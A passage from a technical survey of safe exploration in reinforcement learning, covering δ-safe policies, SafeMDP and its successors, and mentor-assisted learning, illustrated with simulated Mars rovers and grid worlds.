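The third simplification would be to replace the possible worlds with their average. Suppose the rover gives probability ½ each to versions A and B. In A a climb out of Crater never succeeds, and in B it succeeds one time in ten, so on average it succeeds one time in twenty. Under the average dynamics, a rover that keeps trying gets out of Crater with probability one, after 20 attempts on average. Its real chance is ½, because in version A every attempt fails. The average dynamics make the attempts independent, but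 in reality they all depend on which version is true. In the paper's counterexample, a policy is likewise unsafe under the belief but safe under the average dynamics.

### How hard it is to check a policy

Moldovan and Abbeel state that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems with no known fast method, including 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals, and a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one literal true in every clause. The proof turns any 3SAT formula with m variables into an exploration problem.

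1. The home state D leads to a state S. From S the agent can go to any of three states that stand for the literals of the first clause, from there to any of the three for the second clause, and so on. The last clause leads back to D. The agent may also stay where it is.
2. The agent can leave a literal's state only if the literal is true in the real world, so a false literal is a trap. It can always leave S and D.
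3. The belief gives equal probability to all 2ᵐ assignments of truth values.
4. The exploring policy goes from D to S and stays there until the recall. To get home, the agent must then find a true literal in every clause. This is possible in some world exactly when the formula has a solution.

Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that, for any δ above zero, the policy is δ-safe exactly when the formula has a solution. This is correct only for very small δ. A return policy has to choose a literal in each clause without knowing which literals are true, and it succeeds only in worlds where all the literals it chose are true. If those literals involve j different variables, the probability of success is 2⁻ʲ. For a formula with m variables, a solution guarantees only that some return policy succeeds with probability at least 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof works for δ up to 2⁻ᵐ, which is less than one in a million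 for 20 variables.

For a fixed δ, the problems constructed this way are easy. With δ = ½, for example, the policy is safe only if a single literal appears in every clause, which a program can check quickly. Letting the agent back out of false literals would not make the check hard either. The agent could then get home in every world that satisfies the formula, so the question would be whether at least a share δ of all assignments satisfy it. For any fixed share, *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) gives a method that answers this in time proportional to the length of the formula.

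We can repair the proof by adding a world in which every move succeeds. We give this world probability q and divide the remaining 1 − q equally among the original worlds. If the formula has no solution, the agent gets home with probability q. If it has one, the best return policy succeeds with probability at least q + (1 − q)2⁻ᵐ. For any fixed δ between 0 and 1, and m large enough that 2⁻ᵐ is at most δ, we can choose q just below δ so that q + (1 − q)2⁻ᵐ = δ. The policy is then δ-safe exactly when the formula has a solution.

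The theorem is also about whether a δ-safe policy exists, while the proof tests one particular policy. In the constructed problem a δ-safe policy always exists, because the agent can stay at home. Removing that option fixes this mismatch, because the agent then has to go to S on its first step, and if the formula has no solution, no policy brings it home with a probability above q.

The case δ = 1 needs separate treatment. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) studies whether a single policy can reach a target with probability one in every world on a finite list. An earlier method solves the problem for two worlds in polynomial time. For lists of any length, van der Vegt and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as 3SAT and probably harder.

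The problem is hard partly because the agent may have to run tests before it commits itself. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can ask two questions whose answers differ between three worlds, and it must then guess which world it is in. Only a correct guess leads to the target, so the agent has to ask first and remember the answers. The smallest successful policy may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of worlds. In the example with U and L, one such question would make the journey to B safe.

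All this difficulty comes from the agent's uncertainty about the transition probabilities. If the agent knows them, it can find the best δ-safe policy efficiently by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

### A stricter test that the agent can compute

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the exact condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. The agent plans with the average dynamics after all, but subtracts a penalty for each action whose outcome is uncertain under the belief. If p(s′ | s, a) is the average of P(s′ | s, a) over the possible worlds, the correction is

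σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E_β [ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ].

It is zero if all the worlds agree about the action and negative otherwise.

To see why this is enough, let V_P(s′) be the probability of getting home from s′ in world P. Planning with the average dynamics ignores the fact that moves may succeed in just those worlds where the next state is a good one to be in, or a bad one. The exact correction for this is

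Σ_{s′} E_β [ (P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) V_P(s′) ].

The agent can't easily compute the exact correction, because V_P(s′) depends on the policy and differs from world to world. But V_P(s′) is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, and each product is at least min(0, P − p). Replacing the exact correction with σ can't raise the result, so if the agent meets the condition with σ, it also meets the original one.

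For the rover that gives equal probability to versions A and B, the chance that a climb leads to Base is 0 or 0.1, with an average of 0.05. Reaching Base and staying in Crater each contribute −0.025 to σ, so σ is −0.05 per climb. Under the average dynamics the rover needs 20 climbs, so the penalties add up to −1 and reduce its estimated chance of getting home from 1 to 0. The true chance is ½, so the correction replaces an overestimate with an underestimate.

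The algorithm has two steps.

1. The agent computes the best return policy. Under the average dynamics, reaching home counts as 1 and every uncertain action on the way costs its penalty. The resulting value v(s) is a lower bound on the average probability of getting home from s. This is an ordinary MDP.
2. It then computes the best exploring policy, which maximises the rewards and the exploration bonuses subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( (1 − γ)v(Sₜ) + γσ(Sₜ, Aₜ) ) ] ≥ δ, where Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t. The first term covers the return, and the second covers uncertainty about where the agent will be when the recall comes. This is an MDP with one constraint, which a linear program can solve.

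The agent can solve the two problems one after the other because the return policy affects the second only through v, and a higher v always makes the constraint easier to meet. Any exploration method that adds bonuses for the unknown, such as R-MAX, can be used in the second step.

The best policy under such a constraint often chooses its actions partly at random. Suppose that in version A, with δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, some bonus makes hurrying attractive. The best policy then hurries on about one trip in 22, which uses all the permitted risk. Moldovan and Abbeel found in their experiments that agents following such policies sometimes wandered aimlessly. Their agent therefore takes the safest action among those the policy gives a positive probability, so in this example the rover would always walk.

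After each action the agent updates its belief and solves both problems again, so it may later accept a move it once rejected. But in the published algorithm, the current state also becomes the new home each time. At δ = 1 this does no harm, because an agent that can certainly undo each step can retrace the whole journey. At lower values of δ, the risks accumulate. Suppose a rover faces a row of ridges, where each crossing has a known 5% chance of a fatal fall and the way back is always safe. A plan made at the start with δ = 0.9 could include only about two crossings. A rover that replans at each ridge, treating it as the new home, would always find the next crossing acceptable, and its chance of surviving twenty of them is 36%.

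### Grid worlds

The first experiments used rectangular grids in which each square's height is drawn independently and uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 5. The agent can step down to a neighbouring square from any height, but it can climb only one level at a time. If it tries to climb higher, it stays where it is. On entering a square, it sees the exact heights of all the squares around it.

If two neighbouring squares in such a world have random heights, about a third of the moves the agent can make between them are drops of two levels or more, which it cannot directly reverse. There may be another way back up, but the agent must know of it before relying on it.

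Moldovan and Abbeel compared their safe explorer with an adapted version of R-MAX, which gave each move a bonus proportional to the number of unknown squares it would reveal. On one small map, the unconstrained R-MAX explorer got stuck before it had seen everything, while the safe explorer uncovered the whole map. On another, the safe explorer at first rejected a move to the south-east because it had not found a way back. It accepted the move after seeing more of the map and finding a return route.

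On a third map, the stricter test overestimates the risk of getting stuck. Moving east is reversible unless one unknown square has a particular height out of five possible ones, so the agent can return with probability 0.8. The correction for an uncertain step is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt. Under the average dynamics the step takes 1.25 attempts, so the penalties add up to −0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 0.6. The agent therefore refuses to go east unless δ is 0.6 or lower. It estimates a 40% risk of getting stuck, twice the true figure. Half the correction would have given the exact answer here, and Moldovan and Abbeel report that in practice the correction was twice as large as necessary in these grid worlds.

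They also generated random grids from 10 × 10 to 40 × 40 squares, turned varying shares of the squares into walls, and did 1,000 runs at the smallest size and 20 at the largest. The safety constraint increased the fraction of squares that the agent explored. An unconstrained agent goes wherever the most unknown squares are, which is efficient only if it can leave afterwards. If it drops into a pit, it is stuck there and learns nothing more.

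In a workshop paper the year before, Moldovan and Abbeel had tested a version with δ = 1 on similar grids. The agent moved to a square only if the heights it already knew guaranteed a way back. The way back could be long, so a move did not have to be immediately reversible.

### A simulated Mars rover

The second experiment used real terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 5,000 squares with sides of 20 metres. The simulated rover was based on the Mars Science Laboratory's Curiosity rover, which was designed to remain stable on slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees without slipping. The simulation therefore allowed it to descend up to 20 metres between the centres of adjacent squares but climb only about 1.75 metres. The rover started with a rough height map from orbit and measured heights more accurately as it came closer.

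Moldovan and Abbeel ran the simulation for 15,000 steps at each safety level. They measured exploration by how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain (the entropy of the height map) decreased.

| Exploration method | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

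Even at the most cautious of these levels, the rover learned more than twice as much as it did without a constraint, because the unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Among the constrained rovers, a lower δ led to more exploration because it left fewer squares out of bounds. A level of 1.0 was impossible because the rover could never be completely certain of a height. Moldovan and Abbeel give a single figure for each setting and no measure of variation between runs, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

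Another rover had to meet a constraint of 0.98 under the average dynamics, without the correction σ, and it explored as poorly as the unconstrained rover. The problem with averages therefore also arises outside contrived examples. Under the average dynamics, a climb that is either possible or impossible looks like one that will eventually succeed if the rover keeps trying.

Planning with the constraint took roughly three to seven times as long as planning without it. At about 5.9 seconds per step, 15,000 steps need about 24 hours of computation. A rover that takes about 15 minutes to cross one of these squares could wait several seconds for each step, but a helicopter could not. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, object that the method has to solve a large linear program at every step, which they consider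 demanding even for small state spaces. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, avoids this by treating the safety of states separately from the ability to return.

### Harm on the way home

The guarantee depends on the agent's belief. If the rover's belief in version A assigned zero probability to slipping, hurrying would count as safe and the constraint would allow it.

Even if the agent's belief is correct, the definition does not limit the damage the agent suffers or causes before the recall or on the way back. If each fall into Crater in version B broke an instrument, the rover could lose all its instruments and still satisfy the constraint.

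The definition also doesn't limit how long the return may take. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter variant in which the agent must get home within a fixed number of steps. With a limit of ten steps, a rover in Crater in version B would have only a 65% chance of returning in time. Moldovan and Abbeel also say that operators can limit the probability of leaving a given set of safe states, and that the method can handle several such constraints at once. Their experiments test only the ability to return.

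Later methods require the agent to stay in safe states on the way back. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) requires a guarantee that the agent can return to the initial safe set in this way, even though its moves have random outcomes. The method assumes that the agent knows the probabilities of those outcomes but has to learn which states are safe.

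## Why does safe exploration need both safe states and a way back?

An agent that can always return to where it started may still damage itself on the way. If it only avoids unsafe states, it may get stuck where it can learn nothing more. SafeMDP, an algorithm Turchetta and colleagues published in 2016, therefore requires both safe states and a way back. Its rover enters a new state only if, with high confidence, the state is safe and has a safe route back.

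### Judging a state before visiting it

SafeMDP applies to finite, deterministic MDPs. Unlike the agent in Moldovan and Abbeel's method, its agent knows where every action leads, so it can find return routes by ordinary graph search. It does not know the safety value r(s) of each state s, but it gets a noisy measurement of r(s) when it visits s. Every state it visits must have a safety value of at least h.

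If the safety values of different states were unrelated, the agent could learn about a new state only by risking a visit. Turchetta and colleagues assume that similar states have similar safety values, and they use this assumption in two ways.

The first is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel specifies how strongly the values at two states are related, and the relation is usually stronger for closer states. Given measurements, the process yields an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state, including unvisited ones. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. SafeMDP forms the interval μ(s) ± √β · σ(s), where a larger β means more caution, and intersects it with all earlier intervals for the same state. The resulting interval has lower bound l(s) and upper bound u(s).

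The second is a Lipschitz bound, a limit L on how much the safety value can change per unit of distance. If l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some state s′ at distance d(s, s′) from s, then s is safe too. For example, if h is 0, L is 1 per metre and the safety value at one square is at least 1.5, every square within 1.5 metres is safe.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues objected that L is rarely known in practice and that a cautious guess makes exploration slow. The reviewer added that many safety functions have no finite L, because the value jumps when a robot hits an obstacle.

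### Safe, reachable and returnable

Let S be the set of states the agent already accepts, and let ε be the accuracy with which it can learn their values. A new state must belong to three sets.

- **Safe:** R_safe(S) contains S and every state s for which r(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) > h for some s′ in S.
- **Reachable:** R_reach(S) contains S and every state that one action can reach from S.
- **Returnable:** R_ret(S) contains every state from which the agent can get back to S through states in R_safe(S), in any number of steps. To compute it, start with S and keep adding states of R_safe(S) that have an action leading into the set so far.

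The agent admits the states in the intersection of all three, and then repeats the procedure from the larger set.

Suppose squares A, B and C lie in a row on an upper terrace, with D, E and F directly below them. A rover starts at A. It can move in either direction between neighbours in the same row and along a ramp between C and F. It can also drop from A to D but can't climb directly back, and it can't move between B and E. It can wait on any square. The threshold is 0, the safety value changes by at most 1 per square, and measurements are exact.

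| Measurement | Classified as safe | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1.5 | A, B, D | A, B |
| B: 1.5 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C |
| C: 1.5 | all six | A, B, C, D, F |
| F: 1.5 | all six | all six |

After the first measurement, D is known to be safe, and the rover could drop there in one step. But the only way on from D leads to E, which has not yet been shown to be safe. The second measurement shows that E is safe and the third that F is, which completes the return route from D through E and F to C. The rover has to wait one more round for E, because E is two steps from the terrace.

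If the value at C had been only 0.8, the rover could not have classified F as safe, since 0.8 − 1 is negative. The rover would then never have been allowed to enter D, even though D and E are both safe and it could stay there forever. Under reachability analysis, the rover could enter D because the two squares form a safe invariant set.

The same reviewer asked why the agent needs to be able to return if it is always in a safe state. Turchetta and colleagues answered that the agent could otherwise get stuck in a state with no safe action. Staying within a safe invariant set would also prevent that, but the return requirement keeps the rest of the environment open to exploration as well. A rover that dropped to D too early would be unharmed, but it could no longer take measurements at B or C.

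### How SafeMDP chooses where to go

SafeMDP repeats four steps.

1. **Classify.** The agent updates its intervals, works out which states are safe, and admits those that are also reachable and returnable.
2. **Find expanders.** An expander is an admitted state where a good enough measurement could show that some further state is safe. To find out, the agent asks what would follow if the value there were as high as u(s).
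3. **Travel.** It picks the expander with the widest interval, where a measurement should be most informative, and goes there by the shortest safe path.
4. **Measure.** It measures the safety value and updates the Gaussian process. It stops when no expander is left or when none has an interval wider than ε.

The paper's text requires the path to stay within the admitted states, but the pseudocode and the supporting lemma only require it to stay within states classified as safe. The weaker rule is the right one, as the grid shows, because when the rover first admits D, the only way out is through E, which it has classified as safe but not yet admitted.

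### The safety theorem and the starting set

Turchetta and colleagues prove that SafeMDP is safe and thorough, assuming that the safety value obeys the Lipschitz bound, its complexity relative to the kernel has a known limit B, and the measurement noise is bounded and averages zero. Most importantly, they also assume that the agent starts with a set S₀ of states it knows to be safe and can travel between any two of them without leaving the set. S₀ can be a single safe state where the agent can wait.

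They set the caution parameter for the t-th measurement to

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ),

where γ_t is the most information that t measurements can give about the safety values, and δ here is the permitted probability of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits has a safety value of at least h. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements the admitted set contains everything the agent could establish as safe with values known to within ε, and nothing beyond what it could establish with exact values. The number of measurements needed grows with the size of the safely reachable region and with 1/ε². It is also larger when the kernel allows safety values to change quickly from state to state.

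"Everything" depends on the starting set. A rover that starts on a crater floor satisfies the theorem by mapping the floor, even if a much larger safe plain lies above the rim. Its operators could not add part of the plain to S₀, because no safe path leads up to it. The benchmark also depends on L. In the variant of the grid where C has a value of 0.8, F may be safe, but the theorem does not require the rover to find this out.

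The theorem also requires much wider confidence intervals than the experiments used. With δ = 0.05, β₁₀₀ exceeds 130,000 even if γ₁₀₀ is 1, so the intervals would extend more than 360 standard deviations in each direction. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which gives about 1.4 standard deviations. Under the model, a move that barely passes this test has about an 8% chance of violating the safety threshold. They explain that this setting is meant to provide safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run.

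### Mars with and without each requirement

The experiments used a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover, modelled on Curiosity, starts on fairly flat ground. One corner has a hill it cannot climb, and another has a crater it cannot leave. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold forbids climbs steeper than 25 degrees while allowing steep descents. Safety therefore depends on the move as well as the square, so Turchetta and colleagues add a state for each action between the square where the move starts and the one where it ends.

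They ran SafeMDP and four alternatives for 525 iterations each, or until the first unsafe action.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| No preference for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| No return requirement | Soon got stuck, with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety requirement | Crossed the crater's edge and later tried an unsafe action |
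| Random actions | Tried an unsafe action after some exploration |

The rover without the return requirement never attempted a forbidden climb, but it explored very little.

The version without the safety requirement is harder to interpret, because it did check for a way back. The experiment models movement as if Mars were flat, so the rover can reach every square from every other and the MDP is communicating. The crater is a trap only if the rover is banned from steep climbs. Without that ban, the check for a way back always succeeds, so it doesn't restrict where the rover goes.

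Testing separately whether a state is safe and whether the rover can return from it would therefore not be enough, as in the earlier case of the rover at Plain. The return route must use only safe moves, as the definition of R_ret requires.

The comparison covers a single area, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and good exploration. A reviewer of their paper asked how anyone could choose these settings for terrain whose heights are unknown. Two reviewers also noted that the paper did not include an experimental comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel's method. The experiments illustrate why both requirements matter, but they do not show which method explores better or how much computation SafeMDP saves.

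### Exploring only where the task requires it

SafeMDP maps the whole safe region, even if the agent's task needs only a small part of it. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced GoOSE to address this. GoOSE takes suggested states from any learning algorithm that ignores safety. If a suggested state is not yet known to be safe, the agent takes measurements elsewhere that help determine whether it is, until the agent can either go there or rule it out.

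GoOSE keeps the explicit return requirement and the assumption of known, deterministic transitions. It repeats the expansion until nothing changes, and only then takes another measurement. In the grid, it would admit E together with D and F. In a chain of m states where each one guarantees the safety of the next, SafeMDP needs m − 1 iterations to admit them all and GoOSE needs one.

### Unknown transitions and continuous control

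*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. It keeps the transitions deterministic and uses Lipschitz continuity to predict the results of untried actions. Its guarantee that the agent never visits an unsafe state holds with certainty. The GoOSE paper classes this problem as ergodic exploration, in which the agent has to preserve its way back, and adds that the method assumes noise-free observations.

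Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, argued that most existing methods either gave no guarantee during exploration or needed known or deterministic transitions and strong smoothness assumptions. Their method instead uses analogies, so the agent can apply what it learns about an action in one state to similar actions in other states.

When outcomes are random, a way back may work only some of the time. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) deals with a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, where random faults can delay its drive. The paper defines risk as the probability that the rover fails to reach a designated safe region, which need not be where it started. In the paper's illustration, the planner leads the rover out of shadow into sunlight.

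In continuous control, an agent cannot list its states and check them one by one. Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describes two ways to explore in this setting. One restricts the agent to states where a safe backup strategy is available. The other uses model predictive control, in which the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. This second method collects data only where the agent can always recover to a known safe region, so it still requires a way back, but to a region rather than a particular home state. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) similarly requires every plan to end in the known safe set.

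Berkenkamp is sceptical of methods that rely on human supervision or on a backup strategy already known for every state, because they "often solve the problem by assumption". *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier method by Berkenkamp and others, published in 2017 with guarantees for continuous states, also relied on outside help, in the form of manual resets after every time step.

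### Resets and known safe policies

Many recent methods do not require the agent to be able to return, because they train in episodes and each episode begins with a reset. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, write that deep reinforcement learning typically cannot guarantee that an agent never breaks its constraints during training. They aim to make violations less frequent. They train a neural network to predict how many steps separate a state from the next unsafe one, and give the agent this prediction as part of its input.

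In one of Mani and colleagues' test tasks, a simulated robot hand must turn a pen to a given orientation. With an established method for constrained learning, used for comparison, the hand dropped the pen about 6,700 times during training. They report that their addition led to fewer failures and faster learning on this and three other tasks. Each drop counts as a failure, but the hand can start again with the pen back in its grip, while a rover on Mars could not be reset like this.

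An agent that avoids failure too strongly can also stop exploring. In a grid world where entering water ends the episode, an agent without explicit safety information learned to move back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. It was safe and could always return, but it often failed to reach its goal.

Wendl and colleagues rely on both resets and a safe policy known in advance. Their learner, SOOPER, explores an environment with continuous states and unknown, random dynamics, and it must keep the expected discounted cost of each episode below a budget d. It has a cautious policy instead of a safe starting set. This policy may come from earlier data or from a simulator, and it meets the budget under every model in the learner's initial set of plausible models.

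1. The exploring policy proposes an action.
2. The learner adds the cost incurred so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of what this action, followed by the cautious policy, would cost.
3. If the sum is below d, it takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy chooses.

The exploring policy trains in a learned simulation that ends a run whenever the cautious policy would take over. This training favours behaviour that collects more reward without triggering a takeover. Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on cumulative regret, and in their experiments, including some on real hardware, SOOPER was safer and performed better than the methods they compared it with.

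The cautious policy only has to keep later costs low until the reset, and does not have to return the agent to any particular place. This requirement is weaker than SafeMDP's, and the budget is also weaker than a safety threshold that the agent must meet at every step.

Like the shield of Brorholt and colleagues, the check in step 2 does not count risks that the agent has already taken and survived. Suppose the rover in version B has a budget of 0.5, each step in Crater costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The cautious policy waits at Base and walks back from Ridge. Hurrying on the first trip adds an expected cost of about 0.45, so the check allows it. If the rover gets back unharmed, its recorded cost is still zero, so the check allows it to hurry again on the next trip. Over a long episode, the expected cost reaches at least 6.5, thirteen times the budget. Wendl and colleagues prove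 their safety guarantee for continuous states with Gaussian noise, so the rover is not a direct counterexample, but agents in continuous environments can also take small risks repeatedly.

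## Can asking for help or abstaining replace the ability to return?

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner lacks only the knowledge of which action leads to Heaven. A mentor (a supervisor who shows the action they would take in the current state) can provide this before the learner moves, so it no longer matters that Hell has no exit. In larger environments, the difficulty is knowing when to ask. The learner never becomes self-sufficient if it asks at every step, but asking too seldom may lead it into a trap it had no reason to suspect.

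Plaut and colleagues proved that a learner can get almost as much reward as its mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps, even in multichain MDPs with infinitely many states and no resets. Without a mentor, a learner can sometimes protect itself by declining to act, but the guarantees for abstaining apply to a much narrower problem.

### Exploring until nothing is left to try

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that explore without help. Their agents are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, which means they eventually act as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. This is a lenient standard, but an agent that meets it will, with probability one, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, unless the environment offers near-maximal rewards for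 ever. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent that cannot even destroy itself has lost much of its power to act.

1. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action n times and then gives it up for good, although occasions to try it keep arising.
2. In another computable environment, everything so far would have looked the same, but one more try would bring the maximum reward for ever.
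3. An agent that gave up in that environment would miss those rewards, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore keep trying everything, infinitely often.
4. If one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, endless tries are certain to destroy it eventually.

Suppose the rover in version A cannot rule out rewards of 2 per step. The next hurried walk might unlock them no matter how many it has already taken, so it keeps hurrying until it falls into Crater.

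Cohen and colleagues conclude that the ergodicity assumption may have misled research on safe exploration. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the noise isn't Gaussian, but one designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in the real world.

A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward can avoid this fate by no longer exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of ½. Another action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially thinks it 50% likely that this time will never come. One early try is worthwhile. But if the action still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 is 1 in 103, and another try is no longer worth giving up the familiar reward. Such an agent may miss something good, but they consider this reasonable given the alternative.

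### A mentor in a finite MDP

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for a learner that can hand over single actions to a mentor. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes an MDP with finitely many states and the mentor's behaviour in it. In every state, the mentor must never take an action that lowers the best attainable long-run reward, and must take an optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε.

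1. At the start of each interval, the learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor takes only safe actions.
3. If not, the learner delegates, observes what the mentor does and updates its beliefs. It discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

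Suppose the learner in Heaven or Hell picks the hypothesis that action 1 leads to Heaven. The mentor would never take action 1 under the other hypothesis, so the learner delegates. The mentor's choice rules out one of the hypotheses, so the learner never has to ask again.

Kosoy uses a discount factor γ, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The lost reward grows as the horizon to the power ¾, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon to the power ¼. For a horizon of a million steps, this gives about 32,000 units of lost reward and 32 delegations, ignoring constant factors, which grow with the number of hypotheses.

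The mentor can be mediocre. If all actions are safe, even a mentor who chooses at random qualifies. A learner that always delegated to this mentor would keep losing reward at a constant rate. Kosoy's learner approaches the optimum because it uses the mentor to learn which actions are safe and then chooses for itself.

"Safe" here means only that an action doesn't lower the best long-run average. In version A, hurrying lowers it from 1 to 0.95, so hurrying is unsafe. In version B, the rover can always climb out of Crater, so hurrying doesn't affect the long-run average and counts as safe. Kosoy's guarantee therefore covers traps, but it doesn't keep the learner out of a dangerous state that it can leave.

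Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, use a different kind of help. Their learner can request roll-outs, or sample runs, of a policy it specifies. In a large class of multichain MDPs, the algorithm achieves what they call active regret of order √T with only about log T steps of roll-outs. The helper must be able to run a possibly disastrous policy without trapping the learner, presumably in a simulator or on expendable equipment, but doesn't need to know how to behave well.

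### States the agent has never seen before

A learner with enough time can ask about every state if there are finitely many, but Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. In their model, each state is a point in n-dimensional space. The agent does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards, and it does not observe the rewards it receives. It learns only from the mentor's answers. The mentor follows a fixed policy πᵐ, which need not be optimal but must belong to a class of policies that the agent knows.

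Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor:

Regret(T) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜᵐ, πᵐ(sₜᵐ)) − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Here sₜ and aₜ are the agent's state and action at step t, and sₜᵐ is the state the mentor would have reached by then from the same starting state. The two sequences of states must be separate because comparing the agent with the mentor only in the agent's own states would again count an agent that goes to Hell as successful.

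An agent that never sees the same state twice can use an answer only if it carries over to similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. For any two states s and s′,

‖ P(s, πᵐ(s)) − P(s, πᵐ(s′)) ‖ ≤ L · ‖ s − s′ ‖.

P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in state s. The left side compares two actions the agent could take in s, the one the mentor would take there and the one the mentor would take in s′. It is the total variation distance between the two resulting distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of states. If L is 0.5 per metre and s′ is 2 centimetres away, using the answer from s′ changes the probability of any outcome by at most one percentage point.

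Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the assumption could fail for a description that records only the width. A better description would place the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the description, but it must be able to measure how far the current state is from earlier ones.

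The algorithm combines this distance test with a default learner, which predicts the mentor's actions.

1. The default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through its record of unfamiliar states in which it asked for help. It finds the nearest one where the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that state is more than ε away, or there is none, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action and adds the state and the answer to the record.
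4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. At random steps, with probability k/T each, it also asks in order to train the default learner. In a familiar state it still takes the proposed action, even if the answer differs.

The agent therefore takes an action on its own only if the mentor took the same action in a nearby state. If the mentor never hurries, the agent never hurries either, however poor its predictions are. The agent can still copy an action that was right in one state to a nearby state where it is slightly wrong, but by local generalization each such error changes the probability of any outcome by at most Lε.

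### From good predictions to high reward

The proof uses three reductions, each turning a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. For a run of T = 1,000,000 steps in n = 2 dimensions, the theorem sets k = 100,000 and ε = 0.01. The figures below omit constants and logarithmic factors.

The easiest problem is to predict the mentor's action when the learner sees the answer after every step. Known algorithms make only about log T mistakes over T steps. In the first reduction, the learner sees the answer at only k randomly chosen steps, which multiplies the expected number of mistakes by at most T/k, or 10 in the example.

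In the second reduction, the agent aims only to avoid catastrophe. Each action has an unknown probability of avoiding it, and the agent's catastrophe regret is the total by which its probabilities fall short of the mentor's in the same states. Only mistaken predictions add to this regret, each by at most Lε. For example, ten mistakes that each add 0.01L give a regret of 0.1L.

This total must shrink to zero as T grows, whereas most learning problems require only that the average per step do so. Suppose the agent had an extra 5% risk of catastrophe over the whole run, however long the run was. A catastrophe near the start would cost almost all the reward, so the expected loss could be about 0.05T, which is linear in T. It may seem odd that a longer run can have a smaller total risk. This is possible because the agent knows T in advance and chooses a smaller ε, which makes it more careful from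 the first step. (Plaut and colleagues note that standard techniques remove the need to know T.)

The third reduction returns to the MDP and leaves the algorithm unchanged. Since the agent never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, the bound holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. In particular, catastrophe could mean that the next state lies outside X, for any set of states X. So at every step, the agent's and the mentor's probabilities of being in any given set of states differ by at most the bound on catastrophe regret.

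This result also matters for safety. If the mentor would never enter Crater, the agent's probability of being there at any given step is at most this bound, even though nobody has told the agent that Crater is unsafe. In a version like A, where Crater is a trap, the same bound limits the probability that the agent ever falls in. The bound does not guarantee that the agent stays out of Crater.

To turn this into a bound on reward, Plaut and colleagues split the regret by adding and subtracting what the mentor would earn if it acted in the agent's states:

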